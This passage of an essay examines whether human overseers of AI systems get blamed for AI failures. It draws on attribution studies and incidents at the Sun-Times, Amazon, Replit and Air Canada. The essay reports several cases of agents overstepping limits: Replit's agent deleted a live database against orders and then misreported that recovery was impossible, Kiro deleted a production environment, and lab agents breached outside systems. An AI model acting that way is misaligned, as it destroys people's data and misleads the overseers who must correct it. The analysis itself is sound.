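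Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found that a human reviewer received less blame as the AI did more of the work. They asked 300 adults to judge a legal recommendation that had given too little weight to mitigating evidence:

| Role of the AI | Human reviewer's responsibility (1 to 7) | AI's responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Found and organized documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
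| Wrote a recommendation that the reviewer could revise | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked procedure | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The two sets of results are compatible. People may blame someone more for working with an AI system than with a colleague, but still blame them less as the AI takes over more of the job. Liu and Li's result is evidence against the idea that people ignore an overseer's lack of control. However, Liu and Li changed the reviewer's powers along with the AI's role across their three scenarios, so their study cannot show which change mattered. They also measured responsibility only for the reviewer and the AI, not for the institution that set up the process.

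Blaming the AI may not help the person in the end, because an AI system cannot pay compensation or lose its job. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, examined what happens to the AI's share of the blame. They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for invented accidents between the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that provided it. Of those who passed the study's checks, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that the law does not allow fault to be assigned to an AI and asked them to divide it again.

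One juror's answers show what could happen:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the company had taken over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

This juror moved the AI's 15 points to the victim and the user, and also took 10 points from the company. In 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim. That figure includes jurors who spread the AI's share in proportion to the fault they had already assigned. On a stricter measure that allows for this, jurors assigned extra blame to the user or victim in 27 per cent of the judgements.

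A user who types a request is not always an overseer, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who approve or monitor an AI system's actions. But it suggests how people who think the machine was at fault might still blame the overseer.

### Three public failures

In one of Nguyen and colleagues' invented cases, an AI system deleted a business's data without checking with anyone. Something similar happened in two of the following incidents.

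| Incident | Who was supposed to check the AI | Whom the organization blamed | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers recommended books that did not exist, May 2025 | A freelance writer | The supplier blamed the writer; the Chicago Sun-Times also criticized itself | The writer lost the work |
| Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database, 2025 | The customer | Replit's chief executive apologized | Replit changed its product |
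| An outage at Amazon involved its coding agent Kiro, December 2025 | Engineers | Amazon cited "user error" | Amazon introduced new approval rules and training |

The syndicate King Features supplied the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer with a summer supplement, "Heat Index", that recommended books. More than half of the titles were fake, according to Fortune (2025). The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and not checked the results. "I am completely at fault here," he wrote in a post quoted by PEN America. King Features said he had not disclosed his use of AI and that it would no longer work with him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

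Melissa Bell, chief executive of the Sun-Times' owner, blamed the paper as well as him. According to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem*, she called it equally unacceptable that the paper had not told readers the supplement came from outside its newsroom. She also promised not to charge subscribers for that edition. In a later apology, quoted in Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, she lamented that the paper had become a "poster child" for what can go wrong with AI.

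Buscaglia deserved substantial blame, because he could have looked up the titles quickly. But King Features sold the list and two newspapers printed it, and all three had the authority to require a check before publication. He is the only person known to have lost work over a failure that others could also have prevented, so he fits Catino's definition of an organizational scapegoat. It is less clear that he took more than his share of the blame, since the Sun-Times admitted its own fault and suffered most of the public embarrassment.

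### "User error" at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported the incident two months later, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes that report, engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, change the system. Kiro, which can act without instructions for each step, proceeded to "delete and recreate the environment".

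Amazon attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. It also argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand.

The newspaper's sources said that Amazon had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required. One senior employee mentioned a second outage and called both "entirely foreseeable". Amazon denied that a second incident had affected its cloud services. After the December outage, it made peer review mandatory for changes to live systems.

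Amazon's explanation may be accurate, but excessive permissions do not rule out a bad decision by Kiro. An engineer with the same access might well have chosen a less drastic repair. "User" is also a misleading word for whoever was responsible. The engineer may have been able to limit Kiro's access or check its plan, but Amazon had the authority to require a second approval and did so only after the outage.

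The phrase protected the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon wants other companies to use. In this respect, the case fits Elish's theory of the moral crumple zone. Medsker and Virmani (2026) go further in *The accountability vacuum*, claiming that the engineer "absorbed liability" for something the engineer had no way to interrupt. But they cite no dismissal, fine or other penalty, and Amazon's statement does not name the engineer. The case shows that a company can defend its product by blaming a user without publicly naming or punishing anyone.

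Replit responded differently when its agent deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives. As Medsker and Virmani recount, the customer, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to touch live data. The agent then wrongly told him he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive announced a stricter separation between test and live systems and a better way to undo changes. Lemkin had given a clear instruction but had no technical means of enforcing it, so blaming him would have been unfair. It would also have been bad for business, because other customers were in the same position. By contrast, an employer has less to lose by blaming an engineer the public cannot identify.

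Companies can also try to blame the machine. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and awarded the customer C$812.

### When laboratories' own agents broke out

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach.

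In these cases, public scrutiny went to the laboratories and their safeguards. The laboratories had designed the tests, run the agents and chosen the limits on the agents' access, so they could not easily blame the failures on misuse by a customer. A laboratory can still discipline an employee without announcing it, and outsiders would probably not find out.

### Whether overseers are scapegoats by default

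Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organizations often push difficult decisions down to operators or users, and can then attribute a bad result to misuse or a failure to follow procedure. They compare this with early factories, whose owners blamed injuries on careless workers before designers built safeguards into the machines. They expect the same to happen with AI, so that if a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, the nurse who has to check its advice will be blamed for missing the danger.

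The mechanism is plausible, and contracts that make users verify everything an AI system produces would encourage it. But Kroll and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate a lesson. Their nurse is hypothetical, and their historical cases include Tempe and the crash of Air France 447, for which a French court has since convicted Airbus and Air France. Such examples can show that operators sometimes take the blame for a wider failure, but not that they usually do.

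The prediction is most convincing for professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who personally owe duties to patients, clients or courts. But the lawyers whom courts punished over invented citations were not scapegoats. The experiments with radiologists show that an AI alert can increase a doctor's legal risk, but jurors were not asked to compare the doctor's fault with that of the hospital or the manufacturer.

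Contractors, by contrast, are vulnerable because a company can stop giving them work more easily than it can dismiss an employee, and can then tell its customers that the problem came from outside. This happened to Buscaglia, but one case involving a clearly careless contractor is weak evidence about contractors in general.

The public evidence for the prediction is weakest for employees of technology companies. Amazon blamed a user but did not name anyone, perhaps because a named engineer could have explained who granted the permissions. The intrusions by AI agents brought scrutiny to the laboratories themselves. Employees could still have been disciplined privately in either case.

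These cases include only failures that became public. Readers discovered the false book titles, and insiders told reporters about the Kiro outage. A recruiter whose employer quietly dismissed her for approving an AI system's unfair rejections would probably not appear in the record, so the record may miss many of the overseers who were treated worst. But reporters and researchers may also pay more attention to cases with an obvious human culprit or a poor excuse from the company. They are less likely to write about a manager who investigated a failure fairly and changed the system without blaming anyone.

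These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. To find out how often overseers become scapegoats, researchers would need complete records of AI failures from a group of employers, including failures that never reached the press. For each failure, they would have to compare what the overseer could see and stop with the consequences for the overseer, the managers and the system's supplier.
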